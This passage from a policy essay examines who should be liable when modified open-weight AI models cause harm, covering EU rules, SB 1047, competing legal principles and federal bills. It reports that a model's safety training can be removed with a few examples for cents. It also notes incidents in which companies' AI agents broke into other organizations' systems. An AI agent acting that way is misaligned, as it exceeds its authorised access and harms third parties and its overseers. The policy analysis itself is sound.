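A company that has paid more than its share can try to recover the excess from the others. The indemnity in a license like Llama's could shift even the developer's own share to the clinic. The European Union directive allows such arrangements between businesses but forbids any contract that reduces what the injured person can claim. It also lets small software companies protect themselves by contract. A hospital group that buys an adapter from a ten-person firm can agree not to seek reimbursement from the firm, though the patient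 can still sue the firm directly.

None of these rules helps if the only liable party has no money. If the developer has a complete defense and the clinic is bankrupt and uninsured, the patient gets nothing from either. The Directive permits member states to set up compensation funds for this situation but does not require them to. The EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, though *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for legislation.

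## Whether original developers should answer for later changes

American courts have not yet settled who pays for harm from a modified model, and the EU's new liability rules are only now taking effect, so legislators can still choose a rule. Arguments over that choice mostly rest on control, foreseeability, the cost of preventing harm or the ability to pay for it. When a developer hosts its own model, all four usually point to the developer. When the weights are open, they point to different parties. In case A, the clinic controls its fine-tune, the developer can foresee that fine-tuning may weaken safety training, and either might have the money to pay.

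### Control over the choice

Dries Buytaert, who founded the web publishing system Drupal, makes the case for control in *Responsibility follows control*. The argument has three steps:

1. People should answer for the choices that were theirs to make.
2. After someone downloads a model's weights, the original developer no longer chooses how that person retrains the model, what instructions it gets or which tools it can use.
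3. The developer should therefore answer for how it trained, tested and released the model, and other people should answer for what they did with it afterwards.

Drupal already divides responsibility this way. Anyone may copy and change its code, and someone who uses it to run a fraudulent website answers for the fraud. The project answers for its own decisions, such as how it handles a security hole. Its security team keeps the problem private while preparing a fix, then publishes an advisory and tells site owners to upgrade. An open-weight developer that learns of a dangerous fault could do much the same.

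Buytaert would divide regulation along similar lines, as governments do with cars. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet safety standards, drivers pass a test, and in many states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. The bar is an awkward example because the bartender doesn't control the customer's car, and the bar is liable because the bartender could foresee the harm.

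Control is also less useful to people who cannot see what they control, as Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh pointed out in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023). Companies in a supply chain share responsibility for a system, but each can see only a short way along the chain, a limit the paper calls the "accountability horizon." The app firm in case D could have installed its own filter, but nobody told it that the hosting company had removed the developer's.

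Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, wants legal duties to depend on what an actor knows as well as what it controls. A California law makes operating-system providers collect users' ages, and Slater approves of an amendment that exempts anyone who distributes an operating system under a license that lets recipients copy, change and redistribute it. The exemption spares volunteer projects that have no user accounts, but a license is a rough guide to control, since a large company could release open software and still run accounts for everyone who uses it.

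Buytaert's second step also overlooks the decision to release the weights. The developer controls that decision completely, and nobody can recall the copies afterward. A company that gave up its ability to monitor users and repair safeguards has a weak case that lacking this ability frees it from all responsibility.

Buytaert accepts this where catastrophe is possible. If a model made mass-casualty harm much easier, its release could be the last moment when anyone had meaningful control. Buytaert would let a government block a release if it had clear evidence that the model would make such harm much easier than closed models and other available tools already do, and that blocking it would reduce the danger instead of just moving it to another country. As of July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had crossed this threshold, but expected that one would.

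Comparing each model with what is already available could miss the gradual increase in danger that Wallace and colleagues warned about. Buytaert's test also excludes ordinary product failures, so it doesn't settle whether a developer that was right to release a model should still pay for some of the harm that follows.

### What the developer could foresee

On another view, developers are responsible for results they could have expected. Anyone who releases a model's weights in 2026 can expect people to remove its safeguards, so the developer would share responsibility when that happens.

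The expectation is well founded. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, recounts that Qi and colleagues undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. The UK AI Security Institute reported that a few dozen examples and a few minutes are enough. Gomes concludes, however, that restricting open weights would leave the weakness in place, because Qi and colleagues attacked a closed model through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. That is true, but a developer that runs the service can inspect the training data and disable the resulting model.

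Expecting harm is not enough to create responsibility for it, because then every toolmaker would answer for every user. A company that sells a million kitchen knives can be nearly certain that somebody will use one in a stabbing, but few people think it should pay the victim.

Foreseeability normally determines only whether someone had to take precautions, though, and a knife maker can take few without making the knife useless. An open-weight developer can take several, such as supplying tests for modifiers to run. The knife comparison also fits deliberate misuse, whereas the clinic in case A does what the license invites and damages the model by accident. The developer is more like a company that knows its paint gives off poisonous fumes when mixed with a common solvent. That company should print a warning, and a painter who ignores a clear one has a much weaker complaint.

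Some proposals go well beyond precautions. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill makes an exception only for unforeseeable alterations, and that exception will keep shrinking as researchers publish more studies of how fine-tuning goes wrong. The bill softens this by dividing damages according to each party's actual contribution to the harm.

A foreseeability rule can also discourage developers from looking for problems. Ramakrishnan (2026) calls after-the-fact liability inadequate by itself and in some respects perverse, because society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks. If a developer answers only for dangers it knew about, it may be better off not running tests like OpenAI's on gpt-oss. Holding developers liable for dangers a competent developer would have discovered avoids this problem, but somebody has to know what competent testing looks like. Ramakrishnan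 wants government institutions or neutral experts to check developers' investigations in advance.

### Who can prevent harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place losses on whoever could have avoided them most cheaply, since that party then has a reason to take precautions. Hacker and Holweg hold that in AI this is often the original developer. An improvement to a base model reaches every later copy made from it, while a thousand modifiers would each have to make the same improvement themselves. The Future of Life Institute similarly justifies treating frontier developers as manufacturers partly on the basis of who can test and safeguard the underlying model.

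That justification suits closed models better than open ones. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* points out that a modifier that has the weights may be better able to find and fix problems than one that fine-tunes through a developer's online service. Developers also cannot easily stop people from deliberately removing safeguards, because nobody has found a permanent way to protect those safeguards.

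The original developer also doesn't know the setting in which its model is used. If a clinic uses the model, the developer cannot tell that the patients are teenagers, that they write in slang, or that no nurse reads the conversations until morning. Only the clinic can take precautions that depend on those facts.

Some invented costs show how the work might divide. Suppose 200 clinics fine-tune the same model. A good set of crisis tests costs $50,000 to write, because psychologists have to draft the messages and decide what counts as a safe reply. Running it on one chatbot costs $500. If every clinic writes and runs its own tests, the total is

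200 × ($50,000 + $500) = $10.1 million

If the developer writes the tests once and each clinic runs them, it is

$50,000 + 200 × $500 = $150,000

The developer can't do all the testing because it has no access to the finished chatbots. The least burdensome arrangement makes the developer responsible for writing the tests and the clinics responsible for running them. Different parties may be best placed to take different precautions, so it is a mistake to look for one party that can prevent the harm with the least burden. In case D, the least burdensome precaution was for the hosting company to leave the filter on, which adds a short delay to each reply.

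Courts would struggle to make these calculations after an accident, when each side has reason to exaggerate what the other could have done. Regulators can apply the principle more easily when they write duties in advance.

### Who can pay, and whom a court can reach

The last principle concerns compensation for the injured person, who gets nothing from a defendant that has no money or cannot be found. Unlike most large developers, many modifiers have no money and cannot be found, so a rule that made only modifiers liable would leave some victims with no compensation.

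The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, makes some use of this idea. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), deployers could be liable for unauthorized modifications or misuse but could seek dismissal if the developer is available and solvent. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the bill would also require foreign developers to name an American agent to receive lawsuits before making an AI system available in the United States. The Attorney General would keep a public register of these agents.

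Having money does not make a developer responsible for a clinic's carelessness, and a clinic that knows the developer will pay has less reason to be careful. A developer that gives away weights would also face unlimited liability for changes it never saw, and might stop releasing them. The developer isn't always the richer party, either. When a hospital chain fine-tunes a university's model, the chain has more money. Many leading open-weight models come from China, where an American patient might win a judgment and never collect it, even if the developer has an agent in Delaware, because the agent can accept legal papers but doesn't have to pay the damages.

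The principle is easier to defend as a backstop. If a court has already found the developer partly responsible on other grounds, it can make the developer cover a bankrupt clinic's share of the damages, as joint liability does. Legislators could also require businesses that put modified models to dangerous uses to carry insurance, which would give victims someone to collect from without making the developer pay for everybody.

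Companies can undo any of these arrangements among themselves by contract. The Future of Life Institute's two model bills would therefore void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability to others. For the models the bills cover, the indemnities in licenses like Meta's and NVIDIA's would probably be unenforceable, at least for the liability the bills create.

### Regulating modifiers directly

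Liability rules take effect only after someone is hurt. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, by Sophie Williams, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, compares ways to regulate modifications before harm occurs. The paper uses "downstream developer" for anyone who alters another company's model, including by building software around it, so the term covers many integrators as well as modifiers. The analysis excludes people who use a model without altering it.

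They thought such changes matter because modifications can remove safeguards and make a model more capable. In research they cite, most techniques for improving a finished model raised its benchmark scores more than using five times the training compute would have, and many raised them more than using twenty times the compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training.

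One of the three options considered was for a government to regulate the modifiers, for example by requiring them to register, update the model's documentation, test the modified model and replace any safeguards they removed. Regulators could then act directly against someone who made a model dangerous. But they would have to oversee a huge and varied group, including many small firms that cannot tell when they have damaged a model. The number of organizations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from about 1,000 to more than 18,000 during 2023.

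The second option is to make original developers guard against other people's changes. They could vet customers, watch for forbidden fine-tuning, limit the size of fine-tuning runs, or build in extra safety margins ("buffers") for likely modifications. Many of these measures are impractical once people can download the weights. A developer might also evade the rules by setting up a separate company to do the fine-tuning it is barred from doing itself. The third option relies on voluntary guidance and clearer tort law. It burdens the fewest people, but regulators could not step in before harm occurred.

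Williams and colleagues recommend a sequence. Governments should issue guidance first. When they regulate original developers, they should require them to work out which modifications would raise risks to an unacceptable level and to guard against those where feasible. They should regulate modifiers only if serious risks remain, and the researchers sketch three questions for deciding which ones:

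1. Is the original model itself subject to regulation? If not, the modifier has no duties.
2. Did the modifier intentionally or knowingly make a significant change to the safeguards? If so, it has duties.
3. Does the modifier have some other reason to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk? A warning from the original developer would count, as might a large gain in dangerous abilities or heavy use of computing power.

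A modifier with duties would have to register and show either that it had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had dealt with the increase.

This targets risky changes better than the EU's one-third compute threshold, because it covers someone who strips out safeguards for twenty cents. It would not cover the four counseling cases if the small original model were unregulated. If the model were regulated, the hosting company in case D would probably have duties because it knowingly removed the filter. The clinic in case A, which damaged the safeguards by accident, would have duties only if the developer had warned it. Developers could therefore easily shift work to others, since a warning against all fine-tuning could subject every modifier to the rules. Regulators should count only specific warnings backed by test results.

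The researchers found verifiable examples of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce" in 2025. They suggested that such harm is hard to trace and that journalists rarely ask whether anyone modified the model. Even so, the scarcity of cases counts against regulating every modifier now and supports their advice to monitor the field first.

### SB 1047 and the opposite rule

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made original developers answer for most modified copies of the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms," such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

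That duty extended to "covered model derivatives," which included exact copies, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with less than 3×10²⁵ operations. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least that much computing power, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. Below that level, the bill gave the original developer the same duties for an adapter, a retrained copy and a model inside agent software.

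SB 1047 set the threshold at 30 percent of the smallest covered model's training, close to the fraction the European Commission later chose. The bill explicitly kept the original developer responsible for smaller changes, while the Commission's guidelines leave unclear who is responsible for them.

SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care, but not to guarantee that every copy of a model was safe. They would have needed the ability to shut down only the copies they controlled. The bill excluded harm from a model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed to it. Open-weight developers still had reason to worry, because nobody could tell them what reasonable care meant for safeguards that anyone can remove. OpenAI's later tests of gpt-oss suggest that it means measuring how dangerous a model becomes without its refusals before deciding whether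 to release it.

Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost and ignored whether people would use them in high-risk settings. The counseling cases illustrate his complaint, because the bill would not have covered their 8-billion-parameter model, which was trained with about 1/140 of the bill's threshold for computing power. California's next law on the subject, SB 53 of 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks but has no comparable rule about derivatives.

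*SB3444*, filed in the Illinois General Assembly in February 2026, would do nearly the reverse. It would protect a frontier developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

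Suppose someone spends twenty cents removing a large model's safeguards and then uses it to attack a power grid. Under SB 1047, the developer's liability would have depended on whether it had taken reasonable care, including against that removal. The Illinois bill would shield a merely careless developer that had posted its documents online, but not a reckless one. A developer that knew how easily safeguards come off and released a dangerous model without testing it might well be reckless, so foreseeability would matter even under a rule meant to relieve developers. SB 1047 had the better design for dangers that a developer can measure before release, because a developer can publish a protocol without taking reasonable care.

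### The July 2026 dispute over open weights

Open weights became a national issue in the United States in July 2026, after reports that officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models. On July 24 a group of companies published a letter defending open weights, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Masnick (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that Nvidia organized the letter and that OpenAI and Google signed a few days late. By August 3 it had more than 270 signatories.

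The letter concedes that developers lose control of weights after release and that "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse." It still argues against prohibition, saying that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find and fix faults in open models. It asks the government to fund computing access and shared evaluation tools and to avoid "premature restrictions." It does not say who should pay when a modified copy hurts someone, and it has no separate rule for wrappers. Two of the signatories, Meta and NVIDIA, already address who pays in their licenses' indemnity clauses.

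Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded in a company statement that Anthropic had never sought a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, with less capable models exempt. He considers open weights potentially riskier because guardrails and monitoring are hard to apply and nobody can withdraw the weights. His statement doesn't discuss liability for modified copies or wrappers either.

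The two sides disagree less about modification than about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Both accept that a developer loses control of a model at release, and both favor testing, though only Amodei would make it compulsory. Amodei doubts that wide access favors defenders in biology, where an attacker might move much faster than anyone could produce a vaccine.

Mandatory testing would do little about modified copies unless testers also removed the safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Even then, it would miss accidental damage like the clinic's in case A.

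In October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating. Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, and thought it might make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release.

### Federal proposals on liability

None of the federal proposals in the table had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

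| Proposal | Status | Effect on responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in 2025 | Developers liable for defective products, and deployers for unauthorized modifications |
| RISE Act | Introduced in 2025 | Developers immune from some claims over professionals' use of AI |
| Trump America AI Act | Discussion draft, March 2026 | Duty of care on developers and deployers |
| CLAIM Act | Draft, October 2026 | Easier for third parties to sue developers |
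| SAFE AI Act | Outline, November 2026 | Developers liable for their models' unintended actions |

The AI LEAD Act deals most directly with modification, but its term "unauthorized" is hard to apply to open-weight models because their licenses authorize most changes in advance. The clinic in case A could argue that its fine-tune was authorized. Someone who deliberately stripped the safeguards from a Llama 4 model could not argue this, because Meta's policy forbids doing so. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the bill would also apply to lawsuits filed after its enactment even if the conduct or the harm came earlier. A developer could then be liable for an open-weight model it released years ago and cannot recall.

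Several newer proposals respond to incidents in which companies' own AI agents broke into other organizations' systems. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push to hold makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, would extend the law on ultrahazardous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, to advanced AI. That law makes people pay for harm they cause even if they were careful.

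A company that runs its own agent controls nearly everything about it, so it is easy to justify holding the developer liable for those incidents. They are little help in deciding who should answer for a copy that a stranger has retrained. The Future of Life Institute's second model bill, written for the states, would extend strict liability to such copies. An open-weight developer would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophic harm from derivatives, while integrators would be exempt. The time limit is useful because five years of risk is easier to insure than an unlimited period. The exemption is harder to defend when an integrator has given the model a dangerous tool.

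The SAFE AI Act has the same gap as the proposals about rogue agents. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the bill on November 19. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the bill would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The announcement from Jacobs's office does not mention modified copies or wrappers, and the sponsors are still seeking comments on the forthcoming text.

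The bill needs to specify whose intention counts. If a criminal retrains a model to attack hospitals, the criminal intends the attack but the developer doesn't. The clinic in case A and its model's developer both wanted safe replies, so neither intended the harmful one. The bill should also define when a retrained copy stops being the developer's model. The discussion draft of another bill, the Great American AI Act, at least includes "material modification" among its defined terms, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*.

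Other federal proposals would protect developers. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework recommending that states not penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. The recommendation has no legal force. It would help a developer if a fraudster removed the safeguards from its model, but it probably would not help the developer in case A, because the clinic did nothing unlawful by fine-tuning the model and compensation to a patient is not normally a penalty.

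The RISE Act offers narrower protection. The text on congress.wiki would block some state-law claims against developers over errors that arise when a "learned professional," such as a doctor, uses an AI product to serve clients. It makes exceptions for fraud and knowing misrepresentation. The immunity could apply when a therapist uses a model to draft advice, but probably not when patients use a chatbot by themselves.

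A shield against penalties for other people's conduct is fair as long as it leaves developers liable for their own. California's labeling law, for instance, can penalize a developer that knows about a violation and fails to act. That failure is the developer's own conduct, even though a licensee removed the label. So is releasing a model without testing what happens when someone removes its safeguards. A federal shield should state expressly that developers remain liable for such failures, or defendants will describe them as somebody else's misuse.
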